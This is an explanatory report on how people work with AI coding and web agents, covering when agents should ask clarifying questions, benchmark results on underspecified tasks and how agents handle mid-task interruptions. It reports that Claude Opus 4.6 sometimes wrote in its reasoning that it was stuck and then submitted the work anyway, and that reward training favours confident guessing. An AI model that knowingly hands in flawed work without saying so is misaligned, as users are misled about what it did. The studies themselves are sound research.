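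The slowdown is now out of date, since the tools were far weaker than today's and METR studied people who knew their code unusually well. The gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured is still relevant, because a stronger model doesn't make its users better at judging time. Anthropic's testers may have misjudged the value of hands-on use, delegation or both. Anthropic's technical staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as having no AI. In a statement that Anthropic printed in the Fable 5.1 card, METR suspects that these estimates may have been too high. Anthropic itself had estimated that the model less than doubled the company's overall rate of progress.

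METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most may have been left out. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off other developers who disliked working without AI.

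Delegation also made it hard for some developers in the trial to report how long a task had taken, because they now ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. The booking page raises the same difficulty, since it could count as 39 minutes or as nine. METR concluded that it had to redesign the experiment. Its trials therefore can't settle whether hands-on use of current models helps, and neither trial compared hands-on use with delegation.

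### Making models fast enough to watch

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, calls the middle ground between live work and true delegation the "semi-async valley of death", where people wait too long to keep watching but not long enough to do anything else useful. The ten-minute rounds in the clinic example fall in this range. Cognition says developers should either cut the wait to a few seconds, so that people keep their concentration, or make the agent reliable enough to work for hours. It sold products for both approaches: Devin, and a code editor for which it had built a fast model, SWE-1.5, that could generate up to 950 tokens a second. Its account is a designer's rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it fits the complaints about Mythos Preview well.

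OpenAI did something similar in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its coding model for live work. It runs on Cerebras chips and generates more than 1,000 tokens a second. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens a second at standard speed. At those rates, a 5,000-token change to the booking page would take about five seconds with Spark and about a minute and a half with Opus 5.

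At such speeds other delays become noticeable, so OpenAI also shortened the time requests take to travel between the user's computer and the model. By default, Spark makes small edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks, which keeps the exchange quick but leaves more of the checking to the person. Spark is also less capable than the full model. OpenAI presented it as one of two modes it hoped to combine, so that people could work with a fast model while other agents carried on with longer tasks in the background.

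A fast mode runs the same model faster for more money, so the user doesn't have to give up capability. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic offers one that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, or $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. A round with 30,000 tokens of output would cost $2.40 instead of $1.20, not counting the input. The extra $1.20 is worth paying if it saves a well-paid person several minutes of waiting, but not if she is away doing something else.

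How much time fast mode saves depends on what the agent is doing. If the stronger model in the clinic example spends all ten minutes generating tokens, fast mode cuts the wait to four minutes and the session to 21, compared with 30 for the older model. If it spends half of that time running tests and waiting for websites, fast mode doesn't shorten those five minutes, so the wait falls only to seven minutes and the session takes 30, the same as with the older model.

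Users can also trade some thoroughness for speed. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic added a control to its chat and office products that sets how much effort the model puts into a response. Lower settings give quicker answers. Another option is to switch to a smaller model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* summarises the pitch for Opus 5 as matching or beating Fable 5 on many practical tasks while being faster and half the price. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5, best at well-scoped everyday tasks. These options shorten the wait for each response, but a weaker answer may lead to another round. If a quick model took two minutes a round and needed eight rounds, the manager would be at her desk for 40 minutes, a minute longer than with the slow one, and would do 24 minutes of the work herself.

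Waiting is probably the easiest part of the problem to fix, and slowness is one of the reasons people interrupt a running agent. Even if the model answered instantly, the manager would still spend nine minutes reading and deciding over three rounds. Nobody can read at close to 1,000 tokens a second, so further gains in speed would help her little unless the results also became easier to check.

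## When an agent should stop and ask

People delegate tasks to save time, and each question from the agent uses up some of the time saved. An agent that never asks, though, may save the clinic manager an afternoon but give away the urgent appointments. Software designers faced this trade-off long before language models existed, and one of them worked out how to calculate it.

### The price of a question

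*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut used the words in a message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in the details. Horvitz gave each outcome a value, including the annoyance of an unwanted calendar, and the program chose the option with the highest expected value. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in the middle range, and acted when it was high.

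Someone who delegates a task has already told the agent to act, so doing nothing is no longer an option and the agent only has to choose between going on and asking. Suppose that a right guess costs nothing, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c whatever the answer. If p is the chance that the agent's guess is right, going on costs (1 − p) × L on average. The agent should therefore ask when

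(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the agent building the booking page doesn't know whether patients may book the nurse as well as the doctors. If it guesses wrong, the manager would spend 180 minutes rebuilding the page and phoning patients. Answering a question would take her 15 minutes, including the time to get back into her staff rota. If the agent is 80% sure, guessing would take 36 minutes of her time on average, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the average falls to 9 minutes, so it should continue. Guessing and asking would take her equal time on average if the agent were about 92% sure.

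The result changes if the manager has gone home. If the agent stops until she replies ten hours later, and each idle minute counts as much as a minute of her time, c is 600. L is only 180, so the agent never asks, even when its guess is certain to be wrong. It would do better to reduce both numbers. It could bring c back towards 15 by working on the confirmation emails while it waits, and reduce L to a few minutes by keeping the nurse's appointments in a setting that the manager can switch on or off. Horvitz recommended similar caution, doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week.

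Long tasks contain many such choices. If an agent makes 20 independent guesses and each is 95% likely to be right, all of them will be right only 36% of the time. Each guess passes the test on its own, and asking 20 separate questions would take 300 minutes, compared with an average of 180 minutes for guessing. But if the manager could answer all 20 in one message in 40 minutes, asking would take much less time than guessing. An agent should therefore collect its minor doubts and raise them together.

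The calculation depends on the agent's own estimate of p, which may be badly wrong. An agent that doesn't suspect there is a rule about urgent appointments won't ask about it, however little time asking would take. L is also hard to estimate, since the manager's 180 minutes don't include the harm to a sick patient who can't get an appointment.

### Software tasks with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents notice when information is missing. The researchers took 500 real reports of problems in open-source software and had a language model shorten each one until it lacked the details needed for a solution. Another model played the user who had written the report, and it answered questions from the full version or replied that it didn't have the information. The researchers then compared how six models did with the full report, with the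 short report alone, and with the short report plus an instruction to question the user.

Asking questions raised success by up to 74% compared with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%. The models that asked better questions, such as the Claude Sonnet models, looked through the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Other models asked the user for details that were already in the code.

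These agents had been ordered to ask, however. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed full and shortened reports and let the agent decide whether to ask. When simply told to ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When the prompt stressed that success depended on having every detail, those rates fell to 18% and 3%, but Llama asked questions on 93% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder, which programs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, never asked under any of the three prompts.

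These models are now old, but the gaps were unusually easy to see, because the shortened reports had lost most of their code and error messages. The researchers also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, but many real gaps appear later, once the agent has started work.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested for such late discoveries in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Half of their 300 tasks are software changes and half are database queries. Each task has three to five gaps that an agent could not reliably fill by searching or guessing. One query is for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing in the database defines "quick". A simulated colleague answers questions that address a gap and dismisses all others as irrelevant.

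The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Queries, all details given | Queries, agent must ask | Software, all details given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

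Part of this collapse comes from the test's design. An agent fails the whole task if it leaves a single gap open, and Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often ordinary jobs fail. They are still good evidence that a tool for asking questions does little for an agent that can't tell when to use it.

The GPT models rarely noticed a gap and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more gaps but often did nothing about them. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it had written in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted the work anyway.

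An interview at the start would not have solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps in the query tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. The manager would have the same difficulty if the agent sent her a list of questions before opening the clinic's calendar.

### Rules that nobody stated

An agent can notice that a term such as "quick" is undefined, but nothing alerts it to the clinic's missing rule about urgent appointments, because the booking page works without it. The closest test of that situation is *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 48 tasks and either removed the goal, the context or the constraints of each one or made them vague. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total.

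When the instructions were complete, agents finished the task and obeyed its constraints in 76.5% of runs. When the goal was missing, that fell to 12.5%, mostly because agents didn't finish. When a constraint was missing, they finished 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full instructions, but every finished run broke that constraint.

Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, so they estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the task was missing its goal. When it was missing a constraint, success would rise only from zero to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about restrictions they had no reason to suspect.

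The score of zero is harsh, since Huang and colleagues held agents to rules that nobody had told them, and a human contractor would have broken some of them too. But it still suggests that clarifying questions can help the clinic only so much. The manager would gain more by telling the agent what it must not touch than by waiting for it to ask, and Huang and colleagues advise users to put constraints and goals first.

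The choice of harness also affected how often agents asked, more than the choice of model did. Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A developer can therefore make an agent ask more often without retraining the model, though the agent may not ask about the right things.

Agents should also ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 groups of tasks that involved running live software systems. They varied how clearly the instruction identified the intention and the target, and how far the damage from an action could spread. Ambiguity about the target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong one, while cues about the extent of the damage had only a weak effect. The agents gave too little weight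 to L in the calculation.

### When the user doesn't know either

A question helps only if the person has the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to add a retry to an online checkout that keeps timing out. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this and would say yes if the agent asked whether to retry failed payments.

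Liu and colleagues also examined 100 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. But the agent could have inferred from the project 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. If those sessions are typical, a more thorough agent could find about half of what people have to add without asking them.

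Current agents often miss requirements that the user doesn't state, even when they could discover them. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could find in the code, the records or by running an experiment. The user's instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models had first-submission success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they received full instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. Prompting agents to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, rather than as a complete specification, raised the share of requirements met by 16 to 34 points. Having the agent write a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested.

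In an audit of 100 failures, 72 came from mishandling the available evidence. In 21 of the 100, the agent's own test showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. Reading that output would have been more useful than asking the user a question.

Investigation and asking also work well together. An agent that noticed how the last two appointments of the morning fill up could ask the manager, "Do you hold these two back for urgent cases?" She could answer in a few seconds, and the question would remind her of a rule she had forgotten to mention.

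### Needless questions

Asking about everything would catch more gaps, but it would return the work to the manager one question at a time. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on two measures. Recall is the share of gaps that an agent's questions address, and precision is the share of its questions that address a gap. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

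If an agent asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and fills four of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, which gives a combined score of 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the four models on the database tasks, 57.5%, though a little under half of its questions were irrelevant.

More questions don't necessarily produce better work. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks and gave agents a simulated user to consult. In one set of 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Being able to ask raised both models' success rates by 32 points, but Claude gained more than twice as much per question. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on the software tasks.

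Agents ask less often when they are told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the same user. When the user was described as a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When the user was described as a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. Being able to ask raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. The agent got roughly two thirds of the benefit from fewer than half as many questions, which suggests that it dropped its less useful questions first. A manager who doesn't want interruptions can probably get a reasonable compromise by telling the agent so.

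It also matters whether the user can answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared questions that users could answer with questions they couldn't. Users can share an error message or say which version of a program they have, but they usually can't describe the order in which its hidden components run. As models asked more questions, users could answer a smaller share of them, and success levelled off. The clinic manager could say which appointments she holds back, but probably not how the calendar software locks a booking while a patient is filling in the form.

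### How long an answer stays useful

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as the work proceeds. They took 84 tasks from the *LHAW* collection, turned off the agents' ability to ask, and supplied the missing information at fixed points between 10% and 90% of the expected length of the run. Their reasoning begins with the actions that an agent has already based on its guess. If V is what the answer would have been worth at the start and C is the share of actions so far that depend on the missing detail, the answer is now worth at most

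V × (1 − C)

A late answer about the goal can therefore save little of the agent's work, because almost all of it depends on the goal. The results on tool-use tasks fit this. The average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 without an answer about the goal and 0.80 with full instructions from the start. An answer after 10% of the run raised it to 0.78, but one after 30% raised it only to 0.50, and by 70% an answer no longer helped.

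Other information stayed useful for longer. An answer about which file or data source to use still helped a little halfway through the run. On software tasks with a missing constraint, the success rate was 0.81 with an early answer, 0.68 with an answer 90% of the way through the run, and 0.56 with no answer. Some groups had as few as five combinations of task and model, so exactly when answers stop helping is uncertain.

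When Gulati and colleagues let agents choose whether to ask questions in 300 office-work sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 and Claude asked their first questions 43% and 50% of the way through on average, respectively, which is late for questions about the goal. Trinh and colleagues' database experiment shows that agents can also ask too early, because an agent that asks before looking around will miss most of the gaps. The best time to ask is probably after the agent has explored and before it starts to build. The clinic's rule about urgent appointments is a constraint, so an answer about it would still be valuable just before the page goes live.

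### Why training on finished tasks rewards guessing

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. For software tasks, the score often depends on whether the finished code passes a set of tests.

Suppose a task omits a detail and the model has a 30% chance of guessing it correctly. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If the training environment has no user, a model that stops to ask gets no reply and scores 0, while a model that guesses scores 0.3 on average. A wrong guess scores no lower than an unanswered question, so the training in effect sets L to zero, and even a 5% chance is worth taking.

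Adding a simulated user who supplies the detail when asked reverses the result. If the model always passes once it has the detail, and each question deducts 0.1 from its score, asking earns 0.9, so the model should guess only when it is more than 90% sure.

Trinh and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual benchmarks, where an agent that guesses right scores as well as one that would have checked. They add that the usual rewards, for completing tasks and for pleasing human raters, don't penalise a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. In the 2025 experiments on shortened software reports, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked the user which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. Vijayvargiya and colleagues thought it was following a fixed routine for benchmark problems of that type. That is consistent with training that rewards only the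 finished solution, but nobody has isolated the effect by training two versions of a commercial model that differ only in whether a user was present.

### Training on whole conversations

Training that scores one reply at a time discourages questions in a similar way, since a rater who sees only that reply will often prefer an attempted answer to a request for more information. In *CollabLLM*, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored each candidate reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation for several turns. They then rated the quality of the final document, program or solution, how much text the conversation had taken, and how well the model had engaged the user. A question can therefore earn a high score if it leads to a better document later.

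In one trial, 201 people wrote documents with an AI model. Those who used a model trained with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the model without that training. This is stronger evidence than success with simulated users, but the people in the trial were present and could answer the model at once, so it doesn't show how such a model would behave on a long delegated task.

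Trinh and colleagues later applied similar ideas to agents. They trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps it found. Leaving the bonus aside, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one in four chance of being relevant. The trained model asked better questions and solved more of the test tasks, though each test set had only 30 tasks. A version trained only on database queries also asked better questions about software, and one trained only on software asked better questions about database queries, so the training had apparently taught something general about recognising what the model couldn't find out alone.

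*Asking What Matters* rewards questions that users can answer, that aren't repetitive or already answered in the request, and that concern the types of detail most closely linked to success. This takes less computation than scoring questions by the finished work, which requires running an agent through the whole task for every set of questions and still doesn't show which question helped. The paper's small model, Clariti, only writes the questions, and a separate agent does the work.

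On 250 incomplete software reports, the agent solved 22.4% without asking questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5 and 36.8% with questions from Clariti. The last two results differ by three reports, so it is best to treat them as equal, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions and Clariti 3.0. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions.

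All these training methods depend on simulated users who reply immediately and truthfully, and in most of them the user also knows exactly what is missing. Kim and colleagues (2026) relax this last assumption in *DiscoverLLM*, where, according to Liu and colleagues, the user's wishes take shape during the conversation. A real manager may be unsure, answer a different question or reply the next morning. A model trained only with patient, well-informed users could learn to ask too many questions, unless the training includes a realistic penalty for each one.

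### What developers tell their models

Developers also give their models written guidance on when to pause. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, in which the company accepts that waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time. It asks Claude to find reasonable ways to avoid the delay, such as putting its question to someone and continuing with other work in the meantime, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic wants more caution before potentially destructive actions, since mistakes can spread further when nobody is watching, and thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action.

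This advice closely matches the calculation. Working while waiting for an answer reduces c, and making reversible choices reduces L. When neither is possible and the damage could be large, the agent should stop. Anthropic would rather Claude say it can't see how to do a task as specified than bypass a safeguard to finish it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives more weight to what the user and the model agree beforehand. Under autonomy rules that OpenAI added in September 2025, a model should act within an agreed scope, which covers the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it should ask for clarification or approval. It should reduce irreversible effects, for instance by backing up a file before overwriting it, and keep the user informed. The rules also allow the model to do nothing, or to report that it can't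 complete the task within the limits.

The approaches overlap, but they can fail in different situations. An agreed scope protects the manager from actions she has thought about in advance. If she authorises the agent to build and publish a booking page, that scope also lets it open every free appointment, which she may not have considered. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement during the work, which could help in situations nobody foresaw, but only if the model recognises them. Publishing a booking page is hard to undo once patients have booked, because someone has to phone them and cancel their appointments, but the model may miss this because publishing a page doesn't look destructive.

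An agent following either document could reduce the risk without knowing the rule. It could leave the page unpublished, send the manager a short list of its assumptions about which appointments were free, including the one at 11:40, and work on the reminder emails until she replied.

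## When a person interrupts a running agent

Suppose the agent never asks. It has been building the booking page for an hour when the manager hears a receptionist offer a worried caller the 11:40 appointment and remembers the rule. She types, "Keep the last two appointments of every morning off the page. They're for urgent cases." How much her message can still change depends on how the harness delivers it and what the agent has already done.

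### How the message gets in

Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as working in a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the results. At each step, the harness sends the model a record of the job so far, the model replies with its next action, and the harness carries it out. The model can't take in anything new while it is writing a reply, so a person's message must either wait for a gap between steps or stop the run. Interaction models, which take in input continuously, would remove that wait.

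Amazon's coding agent Kiro gives the user two ways to send a message while it is working. In steer mode, the message arrives during the current turn, at the next safe point, without breaking off an action in progress. Messages sent in the meantime arrive together. In queue mode, Kiro keeps the message in a local buffer. If a steering message is pending and the user doesn't want to wait, pressing Ctrl+C or Esc cancels the current work and redirects the agent. The same keys interrupt the command-line version of Devin. Claude Code also accepts feedback while it is working, and Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *SteerSearch* that people can now refine a request to ChatGPT during a long response.

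For the manager, queueing is the riskiest option, because the agent might publish the page before it reads her message. If she steers instead, the agent reads the message by the time its current action ends, though that action could be a ten-minute test. Stopping the run is quickest, but it may leave a change half made, with the new opening hours in the calendar and the old ones on the page.

The harness also has to keep the person's message in the model's input afterwards. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, describes how its harness does this for the Kimi models. The harness holds the new message in a buffer and adds it to the model's next input as the highest-priority update. It also saves a copy in a list of standing requirements, which the model must follow unless a newer one replaces them. Without that copy, an agent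 might take the urgent appointments off the page now and put them back an hour later. The list has a limited length, so an old requirement could still drop off it during a very long job.

### What to undo and what to keep

Once the agent has read the message, it has to work out which of its finished steps are now wrong. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) propose a procedure for this in *Revisable by Design*. They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the model.

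| Class | What it takes to undo the action | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because it changed nothing | Reading the calendar |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Adding 11:40 to the unpublished page |
| Compensable | A remedy that leaves traces | Emailing patients that 11:40 is free |
| Irreversible | No affordable remedy exists | Deleting the only copy of the waiting list |

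The agent searches its log for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It goes back to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything after it, and plans the rest of the job again. If there is no such action, it keeps all its work and changes only the plan. Zhai and colleagues define the cost of a revision as

adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of abandoned work

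Going back further would add to both costs, while going back less far would leave the conflict in place.

Suppose the clinic's agent has read the calendar, built the page, marked every empty slot as bookable, emailed 300 patients a list of free appointments, and written a reminder message. The manager's rule conflicts with the email, so the agent goes back to the point before it sent the email, sends the patients a correction, and takes the urgent appointments off the page. It keeps the page but throws away the reminder message, which had nothing wrong with it. Zhai and colleagues prove only that this is the least wasteful point to return to under their assumptions, so an agent that could undo steps selectively might save more work.

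If the manager had written before the email went out, there would have been nothing to correct. Even a better model could not unsend it, which is why Zhai and colleagues conclude that reversibility limits how well an agent can adapt. Developers can raise that limit by changing the tools or the order of the work, for example by holding outgoing emails until the end. Some conflicts can't be remedied. If a routine patient has already used the 11:40 appointment that a sick patient needed that morning, the agent can only prevent the next case.

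Zhai and colleagues tested the procedure in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on three simulated jobs, such as planning an event. Each revision contradicted a compensable action that the agent had already taken. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores separately for revisions that added a requirement and those that imposed a restriction.

| Response to the revision | All revisions | Additions | Restrictions | Steps wasted |
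|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 3.19 | 1.69 | 0 |
| Add it to the instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 3.63 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 3.34 | 2.93 | 11.41 |
| Know about it from the start | 3.79 | 3.94 | 3.33 | 0 |

The manager's rule is a restriction, and for restrictions, carrying on did little better than ignoring the message. For additions, carrying on worked as well as going back. Going back produced results of about the same quality as restarting and wasted far fewer steps, though it used somewhat more tokens (137,000 per run, against 117,000). With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, going back had almost no advantage over carrying on, so the procedure depends on an agent that can replan. It also depends on the model's judgement of which actions conflict with the new request, and an agent that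 overlooks the email won't correct it.

### Finding the new answer and giving the old one

An agent can also act on a user's message but still finish the original task. Thakur and colleagues found this fault, which they call answer-target anchoring, in small models that search for information. In one example, a model has worked out that the basketball player Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters when the user asks how many countries the team has played in. A model with this fault may look up the countries but then answer with the team's name.

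Thakur and colleagues trace this failure to training in which the question never changes. Two small open models trained that way answered an average of 11.1% and 36.6% of questions correctly when the user changed the question partway through. The researchers then trained the same models with follow-up questions inserted at random points, and deleted any answer a model gave too early so that the model couldn't stick to it. Accuracy rose to 31.3% and 44.6%, with no loss on ordinary questions.

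An extra reward took the weaker model to 39.6% but barely helped the stronger one, which reached 45.1%. It compares each piece of reasoning, h, with the user's requests before and after the interruption:

Δ(h) = similarity(h, updated request) − similarity(h, earlier request)

A positive value means the reasoning has moved towards the new goal. Much larger models may not need such help, but the need for it has a similar cause to the one that makes agents less likely to ask questions: if nobody sends the model messages while it works during training, it gets no practice at responding to them.

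### Interrupting agents on the web

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 165 tasks across five kinds of website, including an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. For each task, they had a model write a faulty first request and a later message that fixed it. The message supplied a missing detail (an addition), corrected a wrong one (a revision) or dropped an unnecessary one (a retraction). The researchers ran the agent on the faulty request to count its actions, then replayed the run and delivered the message 60% of the way through.

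The table shows the share of tasks completed with the message, calculated from the published counts. The share without it is in brackets.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
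| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

All six models made some use of the message, and the stronger ones made more. But the uninterrupted runs are easy to beat, because Zou and colleagues graded them against a request that the agent never received. Opus 4.5 failed nearly half the tasks after an interruption, but the benchmark has no runs in which the agent had the correct request from the start, so the results don't show how many it would have failed anyway.

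Additions barely changed the number of actions, with the average ranging from one fewer to 0.8 more, depending on the model. Output rose more, by 8% for Opus 4.5 and 44% for Haiku 4.5. Retractions saved work, and Opus 4.5 needed an average of 12 actions instead of 20. Most of the tasks that succeeded only with an interruption were finished within about ten more actions. Many of the extra tokens went to runs that failed with or without the addition, so it may be better to stop an agent that is still struggling long after a correction.

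An addition sometimes turned a success into a failure, in one to five of the 165 tasks for each model. In a separate test, the user corrected a request over several messages. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no correction to 21% after one message, 36% after two and 42% after three. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate did not rise after the third message.

Opus 4.5 completed 47% of tasks when the message arrived a fifth of the way through and 57% when it arrived four fifths of the way through. Gulati and colleagues, by contrast, found that late answers about the goal are nearly worthless. The results differ perhaps because an agent on a website can often search again. Zou and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models do worse with late messages is doubtful, because their table has identical figures for Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying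 error.

An agent can understand an interruption and still fail to act on it. In one example, a user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and added partway through that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum in the city. In the failed run, the agent registered the change but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it updated the form and had the map recalculate the route. The clinic's agent could make the same mistake by promising to keep the urgent appointments free without changing the list behind the page.

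### Corrections, interruptions and questions compared

*DeskCraft* tests interruptions alongside other ways a user can take part. Its 538 tasks use 11 desktop applications, including the 3D program Blender and the video editor Kdenlive. In 152 of them, a simulated user follows a script, answering if the agent asks, interrupting after a set number of steps, or responding when the agent says it has finished. GPT-5.4 completed 27.6% of these interactive tasks and 31.6% of the tasks with fixed instructions. Kimi K2.6 completed 25.7% and 33.8%, respectively.

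Both models did best when the user gave a concrete correction to an existing result, worse when the user interrupted the work, and worst when the model had to ask for missing information. Wang and colleagues explain that a correction usually needs only a local edit, while an interruption requires the agent to keep track of unfinished work and repair its plan. On tasks where the agents needed to ask a question, they usually committed to their first guess instead.

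The groups are small, with 17 correction tasks, 21 interruption tasks and 32 that called for a question. One more success would raise the correction score by about six points. The tasks also differed in ways other than how the user helped, so the ranking is only suggestive. This benchmark and Zou and colleagues' both used models that stronger ones have since replaced, so their success rates are probably out of date.

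Still, the ranking suggests when to interrupt. If the agent is only editing an unpublished page, the manager might do better to let it finish a draft and then correct the draft. If it is about to email 300 patients, she should stop it at once.

### How often people step in

In a benchmark, the researchers decide when the user speaks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best evidence on what people do when they can choose. It draws on millions of interactions, some in Claude Code and some through Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build their own agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could analyse only single actions in the API.

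Most turns leave little time to interrupt. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An hour-long run like the one in the clinic was therefore very rare.

That growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people allowed them. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and many people may have returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes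 the same job sooner.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

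This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the default settings at the time made newcomers approve every action. The figures also don't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

As tasks became more complex, Claude Code's questions increased faster than people's interruptions. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. These were the most common reasons:

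| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
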